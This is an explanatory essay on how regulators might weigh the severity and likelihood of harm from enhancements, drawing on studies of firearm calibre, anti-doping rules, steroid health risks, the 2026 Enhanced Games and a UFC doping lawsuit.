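# Weighing severity against likelihood when restricting enhancements that raise the potential for harm

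## Does an enhancement make harm worse or more likely?

An enhancement is a drug, device, tool or system that raises what a person can do above their ordinary level. Some began as medicines, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe to treat a deficit and healthy students take in the hope of doing better in exams. Others are machines or software. Governments, sports bodies and companies restrict some enhancements for reasons that include fairness, the user's health, and the fact that a person who can do more can usually also do more damage.

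Suppose a boxer takes an anabolic steroid, a synthetic relative of testosterone that builds muscle, and hits harder as a result. He may throw as many punches as before, but the ones that land can injure his opponent more severely. Now suppose a company builds an AI model that can find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. If the company releases it to everyone, people who could never have broken into a network can try it, and experienced attackers can try more often and fail less. The number of break-ins might rise while the damage from a typical one stays the same.

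In both cases, the decision whether to restrict something depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. A regulator could combine severity and likelihood into one number or judge them separately. Before choosing between these approaches, it helps to know whether an enhancement changes the severity or the likelihood.

### Severity, likelihood and the baseline

Severity, which some legal and philosophical authors call "gravity," is how bad a harm is if it happens. Likelihood is how probable or frequent a harm is over a stated period. The period matters because a harm with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one year has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a century.

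Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood, summed over the ways the harm could happen. It is an average, so the actual harm in a given year can be much higher or lower. Calculating it also requires a single unit, so somebody must first judge how many broken bones, or how much lost money, are equivalent to one death.

The baseline is the harm that would occur without the enhancement, and only harm above it counts against the enhancement. For example, boxers injured each other before steroids, and criminals broke into networks before AI. For AI systems, capability uplift is a similar comparison that measures ability instead of harm. It is how much more a user can do with the system than with the means they already had. A model that explains something any search engine would have found gives little uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

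### Three factors

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out a formula that breaks expected harm into parts. They use it to model cyberattacks, but nothing in its structure is peculiar to computers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each pathway, meaning each distinct way of doing the harm, once with the AI system and once without it. They then subtract the second figure from the first and add up the differences. They point out that the difference can come from more attempts, a better chance of success, greater harm per success, or some mixture.

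Likelihood covers both the number of attempts in a year and the chance that each one succeeds, because multiplying the two gives the expected number of harmful events that year. Severity is the harm each successful attempt causes. A steroid that only makes a punch heavier therefore raises severity, while an AI model that only lets more people attack, or lets them fail less often, raises likelihood.

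The formula applies even if no one intends the harm. An "attempt" can be any occasion on which something might go wrong, and a "success" can be an accident. Davis (2017), in *A Taxonomy of Harms Inherent in Cognitive Enhancement*, gives the example of brain stimulation devices, which pass a weak current through the scalp to improve memory or mood. Seizures are a rare complication in laboratories, but Davis notes that even if the risk to each person is small, serious adverse effects will probably become more common as use spreads. The total harm grows because there are more sessions, though the chance of a seizure per session and its severity don't change.

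Expected harm is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average harm per success, so modest changes in each compound. An enhancement that doubles all three multiplies expected harm by eight, and there is no natural way to divide that increase among them.

### The same total in different shapes

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes 10 units of harm. That gives five harmful events a year and an expected harm of 50 units. Doubling any one factor raises the expected harm to 100 units, but doubling the attempts or the success rate produces ten events of 10 units each, while doubling the harm per success produces five events of 20 units each.

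| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected events a year | Harm per event | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Attempts double | 200 | 5% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Success rate doubles | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Harm per success doubles | 100 | 5% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Rare disaster | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Doubling the number of attempts or the success rate gives ten events of 10 units of harm each. Doubling the harm per event instead gives five events of 20 units each, so half as many people each suffer twice as much.

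The last row is a separate activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000,000 units of harm, and no other danger. Its total expected harm is also 100 units a year. The increases differ, though, because each doubling adds 50 units to the 50 already there, whereas an enhancement that created the disaster risk from nothing would add the full 100. Over a century, there is about a 99 percent chance that no disaster would occur.

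The spread around the average differs too. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a year's harm is about 30 units when the number of attempts or the success rate doubles, about 44 when the harm per success doubles, and about 10,000 for the rare disaster. These calculations don't settle whether a regulator should care about that spread, or about how the harm falls on particular people.

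### A tool that raises severity: firearm calibre

It is hard to get clean evidence that a tool changes only the severity of harm. Someone who picks a more powerful tool may also intend more harm or be better at causing it, so the effects of the user's intent or skill can be wrongly attributed to the tool. Criminologists have argued about this problem in connection with guns for more than sixty years.

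In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied homicides in Philadelphia, argued that removing guns would prevent few gun killings because the offenders would use other weapons to kill. If he was right about this baseline, most people shot dead by others would have been killed even without a gun.

Zimring's *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968) tested the claim against Chicago police records for 1965 to 1967. It treated the homicide rate as the number of serious attacks multiplied by the dangerousness of the weapons used, a coarser version of the three-factor formula. The police recorded 16,127 non-fatal knife attacks and 391 knife killings, compared with 5,583 non-fatal gun attacks and 777 gun killings. About 2.4 percent of the knife attacks and about 12.2 percent of the gun attacks were fatal, a ratio of roughly one to five.

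That ratio alone does not rebut Wolfgang's argument, since people set on killing might prefer guns. Zimring replied that most killers in Chicago did not seem very determined to kill. In 1967, 82 percent of the city's homicides arose from altercations over domestic matters, money, drink and the like. About 70 percent of the people who died of gunshots had a single wound, although most guns could have fired again. He also compared the location of wounds in four weeks of assault reports, on the theory that location is evidence of the attacker's intent. Knife attackers had wounded the head, neck, trunk or shoulders in 70 percent of cases and gun attackers in 56 percent, so the knife attackers' intent looked at least as serious.

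He then tried the assumption least favourable to his view, counting every gun attack as serious but a knife attack only if it left a puncture wound in a vital area. Gun attacks were still two and a half times as likely to kill. Even so, he declined to predict that removing guns would cut gun deaths by four-fifths, because he could not tell how many killers were single-minded. He wrote that the data supported nothing more precise than "quite substantial".

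Knives and guns differ in range as well as force, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of force. Zimring (1972), in *The Medium Is the Message*, compared shootings by the calibre of the gun, roughly the diameter of the bullet. Fatal and non-fatal shootings involved similar people and circumstances, but the chance of death rose with calibre. He concluded that survival depends a great deal on luck, and that a more powerful weapon makes death more likely, an effect he called "instrumentality".

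Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the exercise with better data. They used Boston police files on criminal shootings between 2010 and 2014, which covered 221 homicides and 1,012 non-fatal cases. They took nearly all of the deaths and a random sample of 60 survivors for each year, which left 220 people who died and 291 who survived after a few exclusions, such as shotgun cases. Investigators had established the calibre for 367 of these people, about half of whom had died. Braga and Cook grouped the guns by calibre into small (.22, .25 and .32), medium (.38, .380 and 9 mm) and large (.357 magnum, .40, .45 and a few others).

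They first checked whether calibre was associated with anything else that might explain a death: the victim's age, sex, race and criminal record, the circumstances of the attack, the number of shots, and the number and location of the wounds. They found no statistically significant association with any of these. If shooters with larger-calibre guns had been more determined or more skilful, they would probably have fired more often or hit the head and chest more, and they did not. Calibre was distributed much as it would have been if the guns had been assigned at random.

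The odds of death, however, rose with calibre. Compared with a small-calibre gun, they were 2.25 times as high with a medium-calibre gun (95 percent confidence interval 1.37 to 3.70) and 4.54 times as high with a large-calibre one (2.37 to 8.70). These figures are adjusted for the victim's characteristics, the neighbourhood and whether the shooting happened indoors. The odds of death were also about 2.6 times as high indoors as outdoors.

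Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In *Guns Do Kill People* (2018), a plain-language account of the work in The Regulatory Review, Braga and Cook themselves describe the likelihood of death as nearly five times greater with large-calibre guns. That figure is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the probabilities is smaller. If small-calibre wounds killed 10 percent of victims, odds ratios of this size would put the figure at about 20 percent for medium calibres and 34 percent for large ones. The risk of death from a large-calibre wound would still be more than three times the risk from a small-calibre one.

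Braga and Cook also used their model to estimate what would have happened if every gun had been a small one and nothing else about the shootings had changed, including the number and location of the wounds. The average predicted chance of death in their sample fell from 0.499 to 0.302, which they report as a 39.5 percent drop in gun homicides. That figure is rough because they included almost every death but fewer than a third of the survivors, and assumed that this would cancel out when they divided one average by the other. It doesn't, because sampling of that kind preserves odds ratios but not ratios of probabilities. Since most gunshot victims survive, a correction would probably make the drop larger.

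The more serious weakness, which Wolfgang would have raised, is that shooters choose their guns, and those with large-calibre weapons may have been more determined to kill in ways that wound counts do not capture. Braga and Cook concede this. They also knew the calibre in 83 percent of the fatal cases but only 63 percent of the non-fatal ones, and their data cover only shootings known to the police in one city.

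Later work on schools partly fills the gap on intent. *Examining the effects of firearm lethality and aggressors' intentions to kill* (Klein, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) used a database of 329 American school shootings from 1990 to 2016 and inferred the shooters' determination to kill from details such as whether they had planned the attack and whether anyone had provoked them. Both intent and the power of the gun affected whether somebody died. Klein reports in *Beyond Intent* that a more powerful gun raised the probability of death by about 22 percent after allowing for intent. Going from weak intent and a weak gun to strong intent and a powerful gun raised it from about 39 to 77 percent. Klein adds that 80 percent of the shooters got their gun through family, friends or informal markets, so its power often reflected what was available. Careful selection of a deadlier weapon is therefore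 a less convincing explanation for the link between gun power and death, at least in schools, although the study was not a randomised experiment.

In terms of the formula, Braga and Cook held the number of shootings fixed and every victim in their sample had been hit, so only the harm per hit varied. This description treats a gunshot wound as the harmful event and death as a matter of its severity. If only deaths counted as harm, the same finding would be about the chance of success, and calibre would raise likelihood without changing severity. Anyone who wants to judge severity and likelihood separately therefore has to decide first where the harmful event begins, although the product of the two is the same either way.

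### When the factors move in opposite directions

Changing a gun's calibre seems to change only one factor, but being armed at all can change several. *Firearms and Violence*, a National Academies review from the early 1990s, splits the harm from guns into how often violent encounters happen, the chance that an encounter causes an injury, and the chance that an injury kills. A gun can raise some of these and lower others.

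Robbers with guns meet less resistance and injure fewer of their victims than other robbers, presumably because people hand over the money. But a gunshot is so much more likely to kill that about 4 in 1,000 gun robberies end in a death, around three times the rate for knife robberies. Guns may also lead to more robbery attempts. They were present in 55 percent of business robberies but 13 percent of other robberies, which would make sense if guns let robbers take on targets they would otherwise avoid.

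For assaults, the review reports work by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Karen McElrath in which the effects on likelihood and severity roughly cancelled out. Attackers with a lethal weapon were less likely to go beyond threats. Those with guns injured people less often than those with knives, but gun injuries were more often fatal, so about the same share of gun and knife assaults ended in death. A regulator who looked only at the death rate per assault would miss the weapon's effects on how often people were injured and how often those injuries were fatal.

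Similarly, harm can become less frequent but more severe across a whole population. *Assessment of Case Fatality Rates and Overall Prevalence of Firearm Violence*, which covers California, reports that non-fatal gun assaults fell from 6,787 in 2005 to 3,803 in 2019, while the share of gunshot victims who died rose from 22.2 to 25.2 percent. Gun homicides still fell, from 1,932 to 1,282, but they would have fallen to about 1,130 if the share who died had stayed at its 2005 level.

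Brantingham, Quintana-Navarrete and colleagues (2024), in *Situational and Victim Correlates of Increased Case Fatality Rates in Los Angeles*, found the same pattern there. The share of victims who died rose from about 15.9 percent in 2005 to 19.7 percent in 2021. Victims had got older, which accounts for part of the trend, but the researchers could not explain the rest. They mention more powerful guns as one possibility, but their records did not let them check it. These trends are therefore not evidence about what any particular weapon does, but they do show that frequency and severity can diverge over fifteen years in real data, and that a count of deaths alone would have hidden this.

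### Four ways to decide

A regulator who has estimates of severity and likelihood still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Braga and Cook similarly say that their result is not enough to show that any particular gun regulation would pass a cost-benefit test. There are four main candidates for such a rule.

The regulator can multiply the severity of harm by its likelihood, and restrict an enhancement when the expected harm passes some limit. Ten events that each cause 10 units of harm then count the same as five that each cause 20.

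Another option is to set separate thresholds for severity and likelihood, and to restrict an enhancement only if its potential harm exceeds both. A trivial harm would then never justify a restriction, however common it is, and neither would a terrible harm that is too unlikely.

The regulator can instead keep a single total but give extra weight to severity, so that one very large harm counts as worse than many small harms that add up to the same amount. One simple way is to square the harm of each event before adding. An event of 20 units then counts four times as much as an event of 10, instead of twice as much.

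Finally, under the severity-only rule, a grave enough possible harm justifies a restriction, however unlikely it is. A regulator following this rule would need to know what could happen but not how likely it is. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has written on the harms of enhancement and how far they can count against it.

The table applies all four rules to the cases from the worked example, using illustrative cut-offs. The multiplying rule restricts anything above 75 units of expected harm a year. The separate thresholds are 15 units per event and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event in a year. The extra-weight rule squares each event's harm and restricts anything for which the expected yearly total of these squares passes 1,500. The severity-only rule restricts anything that could cause 100,000 units of harm in one event.

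| Case | Multiply | Separate thresholds | Extra weight for severity | Severity-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Attempts double | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Success rate doubles | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Harm per success doubles | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Allow |
| Rare disaster | Restrict | Allow | Restrict | Restrict |

Other cut-offs would sort the cases differently, but with any cut-off the multiplying rule gives the same result for the last four rows, since each has an expected harm of exactly 100.

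## How do anti-doping rules weigh harm to the athlete who takes the drug?

Sport already has a working rule for restricting enhancements. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a Prohibited List at least once a year, and the sports bodies that have signed its Code must enforce it. Athletes with a medical need can apply for an exemption. WADA considers a substance or method for the list if it meets any two of these criteria:

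- It enhances sport performance or has the potential to.
- Its use represents an "actual or potential health risk to the Athlete".
- Its use violates the "spirit of sport", which WADA defines by a list of values such as fair play, health and courage.

WADA can also list a substance because it masks the use of others.

### A health test with no minimum

The health criterion sets no minimum for severity or likelihood. A drug can meet it whether it might cause a headache or a stroke, and whether the harm affects one user in ten or one in a million. Since a "potential" risk is enough, WADA does not have to show that the drug has ever harmed anyone. The criterion covers only the athlete who takes the drug, so danger to an opponent does not count.

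This is true of the 2021 Code, which is still in force, and of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which replaces it on 1 January 2027. The 2021 health criterion requires medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience. WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* shows those words replaced by WADA's own determination, made after it has consulted an expert advisory group. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the drafts, presents this as a clarification, because athletes have never been able to challenge WADA's listing decisions. Under either version, an athlete cannot argue that a listed substance poses no health risk. The deletion for health looks odd, because the 2027 Code still requires scientific evidence that a masking agent works.

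Almost any drug can meet a test like this. In *Ethics of Performance Enhancement in Sport* (2007), the philosophers Foddy and Savulescu point out that even water is lethal in a large enough dose. They note that caffeine can change how long an athlete lasts before exhaustion by as much as 20 percent. They say it is legal because nobody thinks it harms athletes, but their own table lists a racing heart and, at high doses, raised blood pressure among its effects. Caffeine therefore seems to meet two of the criteria. It stays legal because meeting two criteria only makes a substance eligible for the list, and WADA decides whether to add it. WADA may well consider severity and likelihood when it decides, but the criteria don't require it to consider either.

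WADA can also prohibit a harmless drug if it enhances performance and offends the spirit of sport, but it cannot prohibit a drug for its danger alone. Foddy and Savulescu give tobacco as an example of a dangerous but legal drug. A drug's danger does not determine the penalty either. The longest bans are harder to impose for "specified" substances, but WADA reserves this category for drugs that athletes are more likely to have taken for some reason other than performance, and says they should not be considered less dangerous.

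Health seems to matter to WADA as a yes-or-no question. Of the rules for combining severity and likelihood, this comes closest to separate thresholds for each, both set at zero. Foddy and Savulescu conclude instead that WADA is not seriously worried about health. They argue that because the Code describes all doping as contrary to the spirit of sport, that criterion alone determines what is banned. Their argument seems hasty, because if a drug is on the list for being harmful and enhancing performance, its supposed offence against the spirit of sport follows from those two findings and does not replace them.

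Setting no minimum level of risk has some merit, because researchers cannot ethically give athletes huge doses of a drug to see how many fall ill. Vecchiato, Palermi and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular Implications of the Enhanced Games*, add that athletes can legally use new substances until WADA lists them, and that such practices can spread before anyone has adequate evidence. A regulator who had to prove a given level of risk first would often act too late. The drawback is that WADA's rule treats a drug with a slight risk the same way as one that kills.

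### How harmful are anabolic steroids?

Research on anabolic steroids provides evidence on both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Some of the harms are common and reversible. Researchers in the HAARLEM study examined 100 men before and after a course of steroids they had chosen to take. By the end of the course, 66 percent had a low sperm count or no sperm, according to *Abusive use of anabolic androgenic steroids, male sexual dysfunction and infertility*, a review. Recovery took about 56 weeks in first-time users and longer in men whose fertility was already impaired. Enlarged breast tissue is also fairly common. In *Excessive androgen exposure and risk of malignancies*, 193 of 1,189 Danish steroid users, about 16 percent, had been diagnosed with it.

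The steroid doses are large. A doctor might prescribe about 100 mg of testosterone a week to a man whose body makes too little. The 31 HAARLEM participants in *Anabolic Androgenic Steroids Induce Reversible Left Ventricular Hypertrophy and Cardiac Dysfunction* took a median of 904 mg a week for 16 weeks. In *Effect of androgen abuse on sleep apnea in men*, a small, recent study, the median for men who took steroids in courses was 600 mg. According to Vecchiato and colleagues' summary of the HAARLEM heart scans, the heart's main pumping chamber gained an average of 28 g, with larger gains at higher doses, and pumped less effectively. The changes had disappeared a median of eight months after the men stopped.

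It is less clear whether the heart recovers after years of use, which matters because a harm that heals is less severe than one that lasts. Thompson (2026), in *Men who quit gym steroids see their damaged hearts heal*, describes a study of middle-aged weight trainers whose thickened heart walls returned towards normal after they quit. But Del Río-Solá, Martin-Hernandez and Santos-Lozano (2026), in *Anabolic–Androgenic Steroid Use, All-Cause Mortality, and Major Cardiovascular Outcomes*, pooled three studies of former users and found that their hearts still contracted slightly less well than those of men who had never taken steroids, though they rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. The arteries may be a bigger worry. Buhl, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit Anabolic Steroid Use and Cardiovascular Status in Men and Women*, scanned 164 recreational athletes and found,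 after adjusting for age, smoking and other drugs, that the odds of calcium deposits in the coronary arteries rose by about 23 percent for each additional year of use.

The best-known evidence on deaths comes from Denmark, where a national anti-doping programme covers fitness centres. For a 2024 research letter in *JAMA*, researchers followed 1,189 men, aged 27 on average, who had received two-year sanctions for steroid use. They matched each man with 50 men of the same age, chosen at random from the general population. NEJM Journal Watch's *Higher Mortality Associated with Anabolic Steroid Use* reports that 2.8 percent of the sanctioned men died over an average of 11 years, compared with 1 percent of the controls. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 2.81 (95 percent confidence interval 1.98 to 3.99).

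The sanctioned men had nearly three times the controls' risk of death, but young men rarely die, so the difference was only 1.6 deaths per 1,000 men a year (2.48 against 0.88). The result is based on just 33 deaths. In a later analysis of the same men, the hazard ratio was 8.90 for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, 3.63 for heart failure and 3.00 for heart attack. Strokes and cardiac arrests were too rare for the researchers to report.

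No larger study with comparable information on individual drug use has appeared since. Del Río-Solá and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found two larger groups of competitive bodybuilders, 20,286 men and 9,447 women, but nobody had systematically checked which of them took steroids. The team therefore combined the Danish study with two smaller Swedish ones and found that steroid users were 2.57 times as likely to die during the study as the comparison groups (95 percent confidence interval 1.98 to 3.33). Because there are so few studies, the predicted range for a new study's result is wide, from 0.47 to 13.87, so a new study could plausibly show no increase.

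### How much of this is the drug?

Confounding is a problem for all of these numbers. Men who take steroids differ from other men in other ways that could kill them, and the Danish researchers matched only for age and sex. Among Buhl and colleagues' participants, 32 percent of current users smoked, compared with 12 percent of non-users, and about 19 percent of current users took recreational drugs, compared with none of the non-users.

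In *Non-Physiologic Doses of Androgenic Anabolic Steroids*, a separate analysis of the Danish study, Iacovino (2024) notes that about half of the 33 deaths were unnatural, most of them accidents, and that nobody knows how many of these reflect mental illness or a taste for risk. The hazard ratio was 3.6 for accidents, violence and suicide, compared with 2.2 for natural causes. Steroids may cause some of the unnatural deaths by affecting mood. In *Psychiatric morbidity among men using anabolic steroids*, Windfeld-Mathiasen, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) found that Danish men who had tested positive were 2.69 times as likely as controls to start antipsychotic drugs in the years after their sanction. This association doesn't establish cause either, because troubled men may be more drawn to steroids.

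The Danish programme sanctions men who refuse a test as well as those who fail one, and 644 of the 1,189 had refused. Some of those 644 may not have been using steroids, and counting them as users would make the drugs look safer than they are.

One of the Swedish studies handles confounding better. It compared 409 men who had tested positive for steroids with 1,604 who had tested negative on the same test, and adjusted for education, country of birth and earlier abuse of alcohol or drugs. Its hazard ratio was 1.69 (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 2.82). If that ratio held in Denmark, steroids would account for about 0.6 extra deaths per 1,000 men a year instead of 1.6, with a confidence interval from almost none to 1.6. Steroids probably kill some users, since the damage visible on heart scans grows with dose and years of use. But the likelihood is uncertain by at least a factor of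 two or three, and WADA's health criterion gives the agency no reason to narrow it down.

### Permitting drugs within safe limits

Foddy and Savulescu propose permitting performance-enhancing drugs and testing athletes' health instead, which would be closer to a rule about risk. Their model is professional cycling, where a rider whose red blood cells made up more than 50 percent of his blood could not race. Blood that thick raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack, and the rule applied whether the cause was the drug EPO, training at altitude or the rider's genes. They would extend the idea to steroids by warning, and if necessary excluding, athletes with an enlarged heart or with testosterone above some limit. The drug-testing budget would fund the health tests.

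Foddy and Savulescu argue that banning performance-enhancing drugs makes them more dangerous. Athletes who have to hide their drug use look for drugs that are hard to detect rather than safe, buy them on the black market, and take them without a doctor's supervision. If the drugs were legal, manufacturers would have a reason to make them work well at safe doses. The performance gap between cautious and reckless athletes would also narrow, so cautious athletes would feel less pressure to take dangerous drugs. Foddy and Savulescu admit that some athletes would still take unsafe doses. Ideally, they write, a drug would work as well as existing ones at a safe dose and not much better at an unsafe one.

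If a steroid keeps improving performance well beyond the safe dose, an athlete who stays within a limit set at that dose is at a disadvantage, and sports bodies still have to look for cheats. Nobody can say with much confidence where the limit for steroids should be, because there is little evidence about moderate doses in healthy athletes. The Danish study had no record of doses, and the HAARLEM participants mostly took several times what a doctor would prescribe. Health checks would also miss much of the harm. A scan can find an enlarged heart, but no blood test would have predicted the accidents and suicides in the Danish study.

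Another reply is that permission would raise both the number of users and the doses they take. Total harm is the number of users multiplied by the expected harm to each. Suppose supervision cut the harm per user by 40 percent. Permission would reduce total harm only if the number of users grew by less than two-thirds. If competition also pushed doses up, harm per user would fall by less, and a smaller increase in users would be enough to cancel the benefit. Foddy and Savulescu's own account of athletes gives this reply some support. They say that the point of doping is to take more than your competitors, and they doubt that elite athletes will ever stop looking for new risks.

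They partly address the number of users by citing interviews from 1992 in which Olympic athletes said they believed that most successful competitors already used banned drugs. If that is still true, legalisation would create few new users among elite athletes. But Buhl and colleagues estimate that only 3.3 percent of male and 1.6 percent of female recreational athletes have ever used steroids, so use among amateurs could grow considerably if champions took the drugs openly. The effect on amateurs could easily outweigh the effect on a few thousand professionals, and a scheme for checking professionals' health would not protect amateurs.

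### Is an athlete who takes drugs harming the others?

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows interference with competent, consenting adults only to prevent harm to other people. This conflicts with the assumption made so far that a sports body may protect athletes from themselves. Under the harm principle, a drug's risk to such an athlete does not justify stopping them from taking it, however severe or likely the harm.

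In *Performance-enhancing drugs, coercion, and the harm principle*, the philosopher Robert Simon looks for ways to justify a ban without giving up the harm principle. He doubts that athletes' consent is invalid just because their careers depend on keeping up. He argues that nobody has to become a top athlete, and that if the fear of losing a great reward made consent worthless, athletes could not consent to hard training either.

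Another argument for prohibition is that users harm their rivals by forcing them to choose between taking the drug and losing. Simon replies that athletes who lift more weights put the same pressure on their rivals, and nobody calls that coercion. He then considers a worker whose colleagues take dangerous stimulants to work longer hours, and whose employer expects the worker to match them. That seems wrong, but Simon points out that long hours without stimulants might harm the worker more than the drugs would, and he asks why equal risks should be treated differently because one of them comes from a drug. He also considers the argument that young people copy their heroes, and answers that they might copy a dangerous training programme too. He finds none of these arguments conclusive, which puts him nearer to Foddy and Savulescu than to WADA.

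One version of the argument from pressure does not depend on calling that pressure coercion. Each athlete may gain from taking a drug whatever the others do, but if they all take it, their rankings hardly change and they all carry the health risk. Athletes could sensibly want a rule that stops everyone, including themselves, and enforcing it would not be paternalism. Simon's question about training also applies here, but it now has an answer in principle. A sports body should ban whatever adds a lot of risk for little benefit to the athletes as a group, if it can enforce the ban without too great a burden. To apply that test to both drugs and training, it would need estimates of how severe the harm from each is and how often it occurs. A criterion based only on whether a risk exists would not be enough, because drugs and hard training would both meet it.

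### The Enhanced Games

In May 2026 a company staged the Enhanced Games, a competition much like the one Foddy and Savulescu had imagined. The businessman Aron D'Souza founded the Games in 2023, and they had no conventional anti-doping rules. According to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026), athletes could use testosterone, growth hormone, peptides and stimulants. The German broadcaster DW reported that athletes could use only drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and only under medical supervision. That approval covers medical uses at medical doses, so it is little evidence of how the same drug affects a healthy sprinter who takes it to run faster.

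The organisers promised that an independent medical commission would examine the athletes and decide who was fit to compete. Writing shortly before the event, Vecchiato and colleagues could not tell from the organisers' website whether athletes could take drugs during the competition or only in training, or whether anyone would test for illicit drugs. Sports Destination Management's *The Enhanced Games* quotes a *Vanity Fair* account in which athletes trained in Abu Dhabi for nine and a half weeks on individual combinations of drugs, as part of a clinical trial.

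Forty-two athletes competed in the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas on 24 May. Muller's *Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, faster than the official world record, and won a $1 million bonus. It was the only world record broken, and it is unofficial. Three of the winners said they had taken no enhancers, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, won $250,000. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) describes a plan to turn the company into an online pharmacy for enhancers, which, if it succeeds, will soon have more customers than the Games have athletes.

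Even if every athlete who took drugs came through unharmed, that would be weak evidence of safety. If each of *n* athletes has a chance *p* of suffering some harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce at least one case of harm more than 95 percent of the time. For all but very small groups, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

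With 42 athletes, the bound is about 7 percent. But some of them competed without drugs, so the number of users is smaller. If 30 took something, the bound is about 10 percent, and a record of no serious injuries would be consistent with a drug that seriously injured one user in ten.

The bound is the same for every harm. It might be enough for a regulator concerned about acne or a few months of low fertility. A group this size would also very likely reveal a harm as common as the fertility problems in the HAARLEM study, if somebody tested for it. But the bound is close to useless for death. At the Danish rate of 2.48 deaths per 1,000 men a year, 42 men would have about a 98 percent chance of all surviving nine and a half weeks, and a 90 percent chance of all surviving a full year. To rule out the Danish rate, the organisers would need about 1,200 athlete-years without a death. That would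 be hard to achieve even with a perfectly safe drug, since about one man would die over that many athlete-years at the rate in the Danish control group. A proper test would need a comparison group and many more athletes.

The 3/*n* bound covers only harm that appears while the athletes are being observed, so adding more athletes would not reveal harm that appears later. In Buhl and colleagues' study, the link between steroid use and damaged arteries was clearest in people who had used steroids for more than five years. The competitors were also medically screened, so they were probably healthier than the people who might buy the same drugs online. Vecchiato and colleagues see some scientific value in the Games if the organisers follow the athletes for years and publish what they find, but warn against treating the event as proof that extreme enhancement can be safe.

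## Is doping worse in sports where athletes hit each other?

The health evidence on steroids concerns the people who take them. In boxing and mixed martial arts (MMA), which combines punching and kicking with wrestling, a drug may also hurt an opponent who took nothing. A steroid that helps a sprinter run faster could help a boxer hit his opponent's head with more force.

The main objection to protecting athletes from drugs is weaker when doping endangers an opponent. Mill's harm principle allows a sports body to stop competent adults from injuring someone else, but not from risking their own hearts. The opponent agreed to fight under rules that ban the drug, and so did not consent to the added risk.

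Some fighters feel strongly that doping is worse in combat sports. In August 2026, Patel, Missouri and Haberlin-Chambers reported in *Can Doping in Combat Sports lead to Criminal and Civil Charges?* that Tom Aspinall, the heavyweight champion of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), wants a lifetime ban for anyone caught doping after a bout. The former boxer Gary O'Sullivan wants such fighters charged with attempted murder. Mishra and Misra point out in *Is there a greater duty to protect MMA fighters against harm* that an injured opponent can lose money as well as health, because mandatory medical suspensions keep injured fighters from earning.

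### Mark Hunt against the UFC

The fullest legal test of these complaints came from a bout between Mark Hunt, a heavyweight from New Zealand, and Brock Lesnar at UFC 200 in Las Vegas on 9 July 2016. Lesnar had retired from the UFC in 2011 and was working for World Wrestling Entertainment. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order Granting Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2023), UFC policy required returning fighters to undergo four months of drug testing before they competed. The UFC exempted Lesnar, who joined the testing programme about a month before the bout. His first six tests were negative, but the results of three more did not arrive before the bout, which he won by unanimous decision.

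Six days later, two of those three tests came back positive for low levels of clomiphene. The drug can stimulate the body to make more testosterone, though it is not a steroid. Lesnar has always denied taking any banned substance. The Nevada Athletic Commission suspended him for a year, fined him $250,000 and changed the result to "no contest".

In 2017 Hunt sued Lesnar, the UFC and its president, Dana White. His claims included fraud, racketeering and breach of contract, but the most relevant here is battery, which means intentionally and offensively touching someone without their consent. Hunt said he had agreed to fight an opponent who followed the anti-doping rules, and that White and the UFC had known Lesnar was doping. He also alleged "severe physical injury" and damage to his reputation and future earnings, according to Courthouse News.

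Judge Jennifer Dorsey dismissed nearly all of this in 2019. Combat Sports Law's *Court* (2019) describes her as ruling that MMA fighters implicitly consent to face doped opponents because doping is an inherent risk of the sport. Fighters who answered the website's informal poll disagreed. Dorsey also rejected Hunt's account of how doping had cost him money. According to MMA Payout (2019), she thought "numerous other factors" could explain why he lost, or lost so badly.

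Hunt appealed, and in *Mark Hunt v. Zuffa, LLC* (2021) the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals revived his battery and fraud claims. (Zuffa is the company behind the UFC.) The judges distinguished between accepting the risk that someone will be careless and consenting to an intentional blow, and predicted that Nevada's highest court would not let acceptance of that risk defeat a battery claim. No one had established that doping was a normal part of MMA, either.

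On causation, they agreed with Dorsey that Hunt could never prove he would have beaten a clean Lesnar, or lost to him less badly. But he could try to prove that he would have withdrawn if he had known about the doping, and that withdrawing would have hurt his career less than losing. Showing what he himself would have done is much easier than reconstructing a fight that never happened.

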